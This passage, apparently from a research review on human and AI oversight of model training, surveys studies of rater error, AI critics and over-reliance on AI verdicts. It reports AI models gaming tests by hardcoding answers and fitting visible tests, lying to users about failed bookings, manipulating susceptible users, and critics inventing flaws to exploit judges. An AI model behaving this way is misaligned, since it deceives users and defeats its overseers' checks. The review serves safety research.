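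Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, rather than by human measures of difficulty such as school grade. Neither easy nor hard training data improved results consistently across the full range of difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most methods trained on short planning problems still helped with longer ones, but the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. Tasks can be hard for reasons other than the number of steps, so a developer who has labels for short programs cannot assume that they will be enough for unfamiliar kinds of work.

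None of these studies measured whether people accept fewer wrong answers on the hard tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that developers could train on easier tasks and hope that good performance carries over to research that is difficult to judge, but they would need either a reliable theory of when it does or some way to evaluate the difficult research. If they rely on human ratings for that evaluation, they could again reward convincing but wrong outputs.

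### Mixing verified answers with judgments

Current training often combines verified rewards with rewards from learned preference models. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), about a model that handles images and text, describes using verified rewards for tasks with accessible answers and preference models for open-ended tasks. The verified rewards still rely partly on judgment, because another AI model compares many of the answers with the reference. Verifying these answers does not directly prevent the preference models from rewarding convincing but wrong outputs on open-ended tasks.

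Experiments that verify some tasks of the same kind as the rest give better results. *TraPO* (2025) trained a model on reasoning problems, rewarding it for matching true answers on some and for agreeing with itself on the others. With 10% of the labelled data, it came close to the accuracy of fully supervised training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also chooses which problems to label, and uses the model's own provisional answers for the rest. In both cases, the verified problems can guide learning on the others because they are similar, and the model's agreement with itself replaces human approval. How well labelling 10% would work when human raters share a blind spot remains untested.

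How the rewards are combined also matters. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) used a checker's verdict to set limits and let a reward model's finer scores vary only within them. This produced more accurate models than either source alone. Simply adding the two rewards did poorly, probably because a high enough score for style could outweigh a wrong answer. The study measured model accuracy but not people's error.

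For tasks without a single right answer, some developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI verifier marks as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two such verifiers on medical and scientific questions, treating the majority vote of a reference panel of models as the truth. Before training, GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched the panel's 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B's matched 92% of the time. In training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the reward and the panel's scores stayed close.

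Even so, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria that the stronger verifier newly credited during training in medicine, and 19% to 28% in science. These figures count only new credits, so they can't be compared directly with the 8% disagreement before training.

### Programs that pass the visible tests

Tests are the most common verified reward for code, but they verify only the behaviour they exercise. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 systems, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run an average of 59 visible tests per task, each covering a single feature. About 93 hidden tests per task combined those features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

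All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of the resulting systems failed the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones under each of three search strategies. In the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The gap was smaller with stronger models but did not disappear, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably help. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs instead of compiling anything.

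Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking, which goes too far. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove cheating, because the program may contain an ordinary bug that the visible tests miss. That study counts a program as a hack only if a monitor finds copied test values or answers hardcoded to pass. The distinction matters less for rater error, since a developer who relies on the visible tests accepts a faulty program in either case. It matters for the remedy, because a penalty for cheating will not correct ordinary bugs.

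Detecting cheating is also different from measuring correctness. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily hardcode answers or edit the tests, and compared three detection methods with human review. An AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. This is consistent with the results on larger systems, where hidden tests revealed failures of any cause, not only cheating. Neither study had people first decide whether to accept the programs, so there is no human false positive rate to compare.

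In real software work, cheating can be hard to distinguish from honest effort. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on a date library that noticed which settings the visible tests used and wrote its logic to fit them. Other agents reasoned about hidden tests and the grading process while deciding on their final changes.

Moya and colleagues analysed when such wrong answers make up a growing share of what a fixed checker accepts. Two effects determine this. First, training rewards accepted errors in proportion to how common they already are, which helps to reinforce them. Second, learning to pass the checker may favour errors over correct answers or the reverse, depending on what the accepted answers have in common. For example, if passing programs tend to match the format of the visible tests, training may strengthen that habit more than general correctness. The checker's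 verdicts don't distinguish these errors from correct answers, so no correction based on the verdicts alone, such as limiting how far training moves the policy, can guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct answers. The hidden tests help because they add information, but they would lose much of that value if developers also trained against them.

### Safeguards against flattering user feedback

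Much everyday feedback comes without tests or answer keys. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users and then tried two safeguards in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used an AI judge to measure harmful behaviour, but did not measure human error or check answers against ground truth.

In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool always failed, and only the model could see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim success. In another, users sought support for habits such as gambling or drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. When the only clue to who was gullible was a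 favourite colour, it learned to target users who liked red.

The first safeguard mixed existing safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour remained common even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

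The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions: a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale with a strict threshold, and the use of vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The first three only discarded the conversations they caught, so a failed attempt did not incur the penalty in the deterrence inequality. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and adding the penalty to the stricter scale did not combine the benefits of both.

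A filter can backfire, as the veto did with the booking assistant. The assistant stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The vetoing model missed many of these conversations, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions explained that hiding an error was deceptive.

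In the conversations about harmful habits, the filter made few errors on individual examples. Most of what it let through was borderline and looked harmless by itself, but the model still learned to produce plainly harmful responses from those examples.

Feedback based on later outcomes would have helped with some of these problems. A traveller eventually discovers that a booking does not exist, so hindsight feedback should penalise the lie. It would help less when the assistant talks her out of the trip, because she never sees a failed booking. In another of the settings, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to encourage them. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it illustrates how hindsight feedback can reward harmful advice if users have seen only the first pleasant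 effects.

Checking real conversations would also have been more informative than the standard tests, which showed no change when 2% of users were susceptible. A random sample of 300 training conversations would include about six of those users, with a 0.2% chance of missing them all. The checker would still have to recognise the harm. An AI judge usually could when the model encouraged gambling or theft, but often could not when it nudged someone away from a booking.

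## Experiments in which raters read model-written critiques

A critique gives the rater something specific to check and leaves the verdict to her, whereas a filter that vetoes bad conversations replaces her judgment with an AI's. Two OpenAI studies, from 2022 and 2024, tested critiques on the company's contractors. In both, people who read critiques reported more flaws. But when the researchers asked people which of two answers was better, model-written critiques made no detectable difference.

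### Eight critiques for each summary

Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The model that wrote the critiques was trained to imitate thousands of human ones. In the main experiment, passages ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, and raters listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Raters with assistance also saw eight critiques from the model (fewer if some were duplicates), sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. They could adopt a critique with one click and edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

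The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, some in good faith and some deliberately misleading, with a serious flaw that was hard to spot. The writer of each misleading summary recorded the flaw and later judged which of the raters' critiques were valid.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Raters' critiques of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |
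| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries in which raters reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The planted flaws give the best evidence because they were known in advance. The improvement of 18 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. These figures are not false positive rates, because raters did not have to accept or reject the summaries. Still, a rater who misses the one serious flaw in a summary will probably think well of it.

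The lower ratings of model-written summaries are harder to interpret because those summaries had no gold label. The drop could make the ratings more accurate, or it could reflect petty complaints. Minor critiques increased the most, although raters also found more major and critical flaws. The share of valid critiques barely changed, but raters wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary. The study does not report the same count for sound summaries, where an invalid critique could do the most harm.

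Critiques helped raters find more flaws in almost the same amount of time. In an earlier trial, raters found an average of 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. When the researchers added quotations from the passage to support each critique, raters finished a little under a minute sooner but found no more flaws. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

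### Knowing that an answer is flawed and saying why

A critic can help only with flaws that it can describe. To measure how much a model's critiques leave out, Saunders and colleagues chose between two answers to the same question in two ways. The first used discrimination, the model's prediction of whether a person would find fault with each answer. The second used the model's critique of each answer, with a person judging how valid and severe the critiques were. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about quality that its critiques do not convey.

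On summaries, the prediction picked better answers than critiques did, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. The same was true of logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and on a reading test. Critiques have an advantage in this comparison because a person or an answer key checks them, so a model can guess at flaws and get credit for the guesses that turn out right. The prediction, however, can use clues that would be useless in a critique. For example, a model might recognise a writer's style and know that this writer makes many mistakes, without having found one in the summary.

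This gap matters for training because raters who rely on a model's critiques will not mark down answers whose flaws it cannot explain. Training may then favour those flaws, even if the model can write good answers.

A critic may also reveal flaws that a discriminator trained on human labels would miss. If nobody knows about a common security hole, raters will label the affected programs as safe, and a discriminator will learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the hole well enough for someone to confirm it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) looked at the 10% of cases in which their best discriminator was most confidently wrong about whether someone had tampered with a program. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of those cases.

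### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues' critic, CriticGPT, came from the GPT-4 family and reviewed computer code. Unlike the earlier critic, it learned from people's ratings of its critiques:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
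2. The same contractors compared three model-written critiques of the altered program with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed a severe problem, made a trivial complaint or invented a problem, and they also rated its overall quality.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning with PPO adjusted the critic to raise the reward model's score.
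5. When the trained critic reviewed a program, a search procedure made it quote a piece of code and comment on it, kept the two best of each set of continuations, and repeated this over four rounds. From the resulting 28 candidates it chose the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ produces longer critiques with more comments. The standard setting gave about four.

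In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only in the folder `/safedir`. Its program checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so a file in a folder called `/safedir-old` would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out this flaw but exaggerated the severity of other issues in the same program, which shows why raters can't judge a program by the number of complaints alone.

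Planting bugs gave the contractors a known bug to judge critiques against, and they agreed more often about which critique was better when they had one. In an automated version of the human evaluation, critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse at finding both planted and natural errors.

### What the critic found and what people added

On programs with planted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than human contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because some didn't know a particular library and some bugs were very hard to find. The researchers expect that other people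 could outperform CriticGPT.

The study also used natural errors that ChatGPT had made. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these errors to human critiques 62.8% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* also gives a figure of 63% for natural errors, but that figure compares CriticGPT's critiques with ChatGPT's.

An earlier rater had already caught all the natural errors in this test, so they are little help in estimating the false positive rate, which depends on errors that raters accept. The researchers also had the critic re-review ChatGPT training answers that raters had called flawless. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and usually more severe, but people had written them, and a model's own mistakes may look different.

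In another condition, contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. The resulting reviews covered severe problems more completely than those of unaided contractors, but no more completely than CriticGPT's own critiques. The contractors helped mainly by removing false or trivial complaints, though more of these remained than in unaided contractors' reviews. Raters preferred the joint reviews to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, close to the 62.8% for CriticGPT's critiques alone.

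### When people had to choose the right answer

Finding more flaws helps RLHF only if it leads to better judgments. Both research teams tested whether critiques help people choose the better of two answers, and both report disappointing results in an appendix.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped people compare answers before they settled on the task of finding flaws. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the truth and measured how often one person agreed with it. Critiques written by people improved agreement by a statistically significant amount, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. Assistance did make comparisons faster, but the researchers dropped the task because it needed far more labelling to show any effect. The combined judgment was also a poor standard for accuracy, because five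 unassisted people can all miss the same flaw, and a critique that exposed it would then make the assisted rater appear less accurate.

McAleese and colleagues had better ground truth, because they used pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems in which one solution passed a full test suite and the other failed it. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution, without running any code. Giving them a critique of each solution raised their accuracy only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder.

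The researchers' explanation is worrying for training. They had to sample many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at each. Reinforcement learning also tries many outputs and reinforces those that pass, so a critic that makes one attempt may again be at a disadvantage. But this was an early critic without the search procedure, and models have since become far better at finding bugs, so the result is weak evidence about what a current critic could do for raters.

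An independent experiment with professional developers suggests another reason why more comments may not reduce the number of missed errors. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 people. Some reviewers had no review to start from, some were given one written by GPT-4, and some were given a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted issue.

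| Starting point | Average number of issues reported | Planted issues found |
|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 7.7 | Median of 50% |
| GPT-4 review | 11.8 | Median of 50% |
| Review listing every planted issue | 9.6 | Usually all |

The GPT-4 reviews already contained an average of 42% of the planted issues, so the developers added few of their own. Developers with an AI review mostly commented on the lines it had flagged, while those without one looked in more varied places. The AI review seems to have replaced part of the developers' own search. Most of the extra issues were less serious than the planted ones, and the developers neither saved time nor felt more confident.

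Reviewers kept nearly all the true complaints when they had a complete list, so the critic's failure to find more issues was a serious bottleneck. But they also kept an average of 89% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews, so the experiment is not strong evidence that people can filter out bad complaints. The comparison between GPT-4's help and no help is imprecise. According to Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the help could have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. Many of the planted issues, such as duplicated code, made the program harder to maintain but did not make it give wrong results.

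*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites these findings as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments. Reviewers would then search the whole program before the AI's review drew their attention to particular lines.

### What false alarms cost

McAleese and colleagues found that critics that make more claims catch more real bugs but also invent more. They describe this as a trade-off between recall, the share of real flaws that a critic finds, and precision, the share of its complaints that are true. Changing λ moves the critic along this trade-off, but the researchers do not know which setting produces the best ratings. Finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

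In a hypothetical example, raters without help accept 80% of correct answers and 41% of wrong ones. A cautious critic finds the flaw in 50% of wrong answers and invents one in 10% of correct answers. An aggressive critic finds the flaw in 80% of wrong answers but invents one in 50% of correct answers. Raters always reject an answer when the critic points to a real flaw. When the critic invents a flaw, half the raters who would have accepted the answer reject it.

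| | No critic | Cautious critic | Aggressive critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | – | 50% | 80% |
| Precision, if half of answers are correct | – | 83% | 62% |
| Precision, if 90% of answers are correct | – | 36% | 15% |
| Correct answers accepted (t) | 80% | 76% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 41% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Overall error, if half of answers are correct | 30.5% | 22.3% | 24.1% |
| Overall error, if 90% of answers are correct | 22.1% | 23.7% | 36.8% |

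Both critics greatly reduce the share of wrong answers that raters accept. But if the model is usually right, both make raters less accurate overall, because there are far more correct answers to raise false alarms about. The same critic can therefore make raters more accurate when the model is weak but less accurate when it is strong. The critic's precision also falls as the model improves.

For training, the difference t − f matters more than overall accuracy. It rises from 0.39 without a critic to about 0.56 with the cautious critic and 0.52 with the aggressive one, so either should give a stronger training signal. The gain depends on how readily raters believe false alarms. If raters believed every false alarm, the aggressive critic would lower t to 40% and t − f to about 0.32, worse than with no critic.

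The example also assumes that the critic is equally likely to catch errors that raters would accept and errors they would catch on their own. If it caught only the second kind, f would stay at 41%. A critic that finds no errors in an answer may also reassure the rater. If raters accepted 82% of the wrong answers that the cautious critic missed, f would again be 41%.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI chose a balance for a later code reviewer. They want to show comments that maximise

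P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If a false alarm leads someone to reject good work, and so wastes 60 minutes instead of 10, the threshold rises to about 54%.

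For automatic checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues do the opposite, tolerating more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. That fits the example as long as false alarms fall on correct answers at random. If a critic always flags the same unfamiliar but valid method as wrong, training will teach the policy to avoid it. The researchers similarly warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker may become overly cautious or stylised. They therefore treat a critic for training and a reviewer for people as separate problems.

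### Critics that learn to persuade

If raters' approval can reward convincing but wrong answers, it can also reward convincing but wrong critiques. CriticGPT's reward depended on how contractors ranked its critiques, so it could have earned a higher reward by inventing a plausible bug they could not rule out or by making a small fault sound dangerous. Saunders and colleagues' critic was less exposed to this problem because it was trained only to imitate human-written critiques.

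Planting bugs partly protects against persuasive but wrong critiques, because a contractor who inserted a bug knows when a critique has missed it. She doesn't have that knowledge about the critique's other comments, so a critique could find the planted bug and also invent two more. Contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it had invented a problem. They judged that CriticGPT invented problems less often than ChatGPT, which is encouraging, but CriticGPT might have learned to persuade these same contractors. Training on planted bugs also led CriticGPT to stop mentioning many types of error that people rarely planted.

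Direct evidence of persuasion comes from critics trained against AI judges. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions and to object only to important flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, because the reward for raising doubts outweighed the instruction. A critic told to make the strongest case against every solution came to behave the same way. Some of its objections were sound, such as pointing out a skipped step, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether it allowed complex numbers. Kenton and colleagues also describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the answers became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

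Another of their experiments rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. It did learn to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. Human raters might also reject a true critique that they can't follow, so removing the incentive to mislead would not be enough to make a critic useful.

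Another possible defence is to let the author of an answer reply to the critic. Using a deliberately weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues found that verdicts stayed more accurate during training when the author could reply, although the author also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train the debaters, found that replies did not make verdicts more or less accurate and that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

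### Critics trained against verified errors

A critic's reward can depend on whether its verdict is right, but this does not ensure that its reasons are. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the critic wrote an analysis and predicted the score. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward was

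1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

A critic that gave a bad proof the right score for an invented reason would therefore earn full reward. To prevent this, the researchers had experts rate the critic's analyses and trained a second model to predict those ratings by checking whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the critic's reward by this model's rating. On new proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic predicted scores only as accurately as before, so a test of the scores alone would have missed the improvement. However, the second model also measured the improvement, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain may be an artefact.

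Other researchers reward critiques that help a model correct its answer. This requires a gold label for the corrected answer, but nobody has to judge the critique. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses critiques from a weak model to train a stronger one, and keeps a critique only if the stronger model answers correctly after reading it. Because a model can fix its own mistake after reading a vague or irrelevant comment, the method also checks each critique against a list of quality criteria.

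*Critique-RL* (2025) examined 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 96.2% of them the critic had correctly judged the original answer, and 93.3% were rated high quality. These figures cover only successful critiques, so they don't measure how often the critic attacked a correct answer. The paper also shows a partly trained critic that noticed an error but gave such poor advice that the revised answer was still wrong. That critique might still have helped a rater, who only needs to know that the answer is wrong and be able to confirm it.

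*RefCritic* (2025) tested whether critics could locate the errors in solutions, and its two versions averaged 68 and 77 on the ProcessBench test. During training, the average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens in one version and from 3,000 to 8,000 in the other. Outputs this long may help another model correct its work, but a rater with a few minutes per answer could not read them carefully. None of these tests measured whether people who read the critiques accepted fewer wrong answers.

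### Training a policy with a critic's help

McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal test would train one policy on ratings from assisted contractors and another on ratings from unassisted ones, then compare the code the two policies write. They found this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They note that this assumption could be wrong, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent errors in the ratings could make training worse. Saunders and colleagues also left training on assisted ratings to future work.

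The Gemini experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes close to this test but uses an AI judge instead of the contractors. Its critic kept learning alongside the policy, which seems to have mattered, because preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn gave results about the same as without a critic, or worse. The OpenAI studies tested a fixed critic on fixed answers.

People did use critiques in the training of DeepSeekMath-V2. As the model that wrote proofs improved, its errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues gave the experts several of the critic's analyses of each proof. The experts' scores then helped to retrain the critic, and the critic's scores served as the reward for writing proofs. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

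- The critic analysed each proof many times, and further checks tested whether the flaws it reported were real.
- If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed these checks, the proof received that score.
- If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof counted as correct.
- The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

The researchers say that the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgments. With extensive search, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders. This is good evidence that critics can help train a strong policy in a field where experts can confirm a reported flaw. But the study had no comparison group of unassisted experts and did not measure how often the assisted experts accepted a faulty proof,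 so it cannot show how much the critiques reduced rater error.

Some reward models also write critiques before they score an answer, and human critiques can help train them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards the model when its main arguments match those in a human critique, and the resulting model predicted human preferences better than one trained on the preferences alone. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained on 60,000 comparisons and varied how many came with a human critique, from none to 12,000. More critiques led to better benchmark results and better critiques from the model. These studies measure the reward model's accuracy or the resulting policy's performance, not how often raters are wrong. If the people who wrote the critiques had all missed the same flaw, the reward model could learn to overlook it too, and matching their arguments more closely would still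 count as an improvement.

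## Experiments in which AI help makes raters trust wrong answers

Many AI assistants give raters a conclusion as well as a critique they can check. A rater who repeats an accurate assistant's verdicts will be accurate too, but she will catch none of its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls this mere compliance. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, so that a rater does worse with help than she would alone. It may not show up in average accuracy, so the most useful experiments report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

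### Evidence with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an assistant's output help raters and which mislead them. Raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three people from a separate pool trained in fact-checking as the correct answer for each sentence.

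The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The assistant matched 87.7% of the gold labels, while unaided raters recruited online matched 75.1% on average.

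The main test of assistance used the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right about only 60.5% of them. One group of raters worked alone, and nine other groups saw different parts of the assistant's output, with an average of 72 people per group.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
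|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of 45% follows from the other two in its row.)

Evidence alone helped raters when the assistant was right and did not measurably harm them when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right, by about 15 points, but harmed raters by about 16 points when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall figure looks like a small, harmless improvement.

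Showing the assistant's confidence as well did not prevent over-reliance, even though every score in this set was low enough to serve as a warning. Raters also did significantly worse where the assistant was wrong if they saw its verdict and confidence score without its reasoning. When they saw only the overall verdict, the loss was smaller and could have been due to chance. Raw search results without selected quotations made no difference, and raters who saw them took the longest.

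Quoted evidence may be safer because it can be sound even if the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was, so the 64.0% figure doesn't isolate the effect of misleading quotations, which might do more harm.

The benefit of evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Evidence was the only one of nine kinds of help to improve overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. The comparison is also too small to rule out a loss of around five points where the assistant was wrong. The figures count both false sentences called accurate and true ones called inaccurate as wrong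 verdicts, so none of them is a false positive rate.

The kind of help that raises average accuracy most depends on how often the assistant is right. If the gains and losses in the table also applied to a set where it was right 90% of the time, reasoning and verdicts would raise average accuracy by about 12 points and evidence alone by about 7. A developer who compared only averages would choose the reasoning and verdicts, and raters would miss more of the assistant's mistakes than with evidence alone.

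Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the assistant got wrong. But raters who were offered the same bonus and saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than raters who had no help. A bonus for correct answers may encourage careful work, but it also encourages raters to defer to the assistant if they believe it knows better.

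People can also follow wrong verdicts even when they can read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people each assess eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two source documents they could open. The AI was wrong on half the claims. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, although 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

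Adding an explanation of the verdict, or of the AI's uncertainty, did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiment, in which reasoning did harm. However, Warren and colleagues offered people a cautious option, and eight claims are too few to show how explanations work in general. Every participant also had access to the evidence, so we cannot tell from this experiment how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without it.

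### Sending uncertain cases to people

Confidence-based routing uses the AI's verdict where it is confident and a human's verdict where it is not. The resulting accuracy is

AI accuracy + share sent to people × (human accuracy on that share − AI accuracy on that share).

Routing therefore works only if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive. They don't need to do better overall.

Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 low-confidence sentences, or 14.6% of the total. The majority verdict of several unassisted raters was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later round, raters saw search results and quoted evidence, and their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

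These results show that people and an AI can do better together even if the AI is more accurate on its own. But the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the benefit, which tends to exaggerate it. The last step, from 89.3% to 91.3%, is also hard to attribute to the evidence. The researchers compared the new ratings with unassisted ones from the first round and let people from earlier rounds take part again, so some raters had practised.

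Routing leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. The reported accuracies imply that the assistant was wrong on about 236 sentences, and that about 125 of these were above the threshold, so no rater in the routed system would have seen them. Even perfect human verdicts on the other sentences would have left overall accuracy at about 93.5%. If a developer used routed verdicts as a training reward, the policy could learn to make the mistakes that the AI checker confidently accepts.

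### When practised raters no longer needed the help

Jain and colleagues ran another set of experiments after raters had gained experience with this task and similar ones. The raters' average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences. On the low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time without help. Showing them evidence did not significantly improve their accuracy, and showing them the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

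| Verdicts used for the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| Practised raters, no help | 90.3% |
| Practised raters, evidence only | 90.5% |
| Practised raters, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Practised raters, the same with confidence scores | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the AI alone, but evidence added only 0.2 points. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because all the groups of raters worked in the same period. It suggests that practice may account for much of the rise to 91.3%. However, the two rounds are not directly comparable, because the earlier result also used more ratings per sentence.

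A developer therefore cannot test an assistant once and assume the result will last. Help that makes up for a beginner's weak searching may be useless once she has learned to search well, but a wrong verdict can still mislead her. The new ratings also covered the same sentences as before, so this round doesn't show whether the chosen threshold works on new material.

### A wider test with smaller gains

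In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether these methods work beyond fact-checking. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including expert science questions, logic puzzles, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 420 people recruited online gave verdicts without assistance. They excluded one set of 300 factual questions from the routing tests because the AI answered 98.3% of them correctly, which left people almost no room to improve on its answers.

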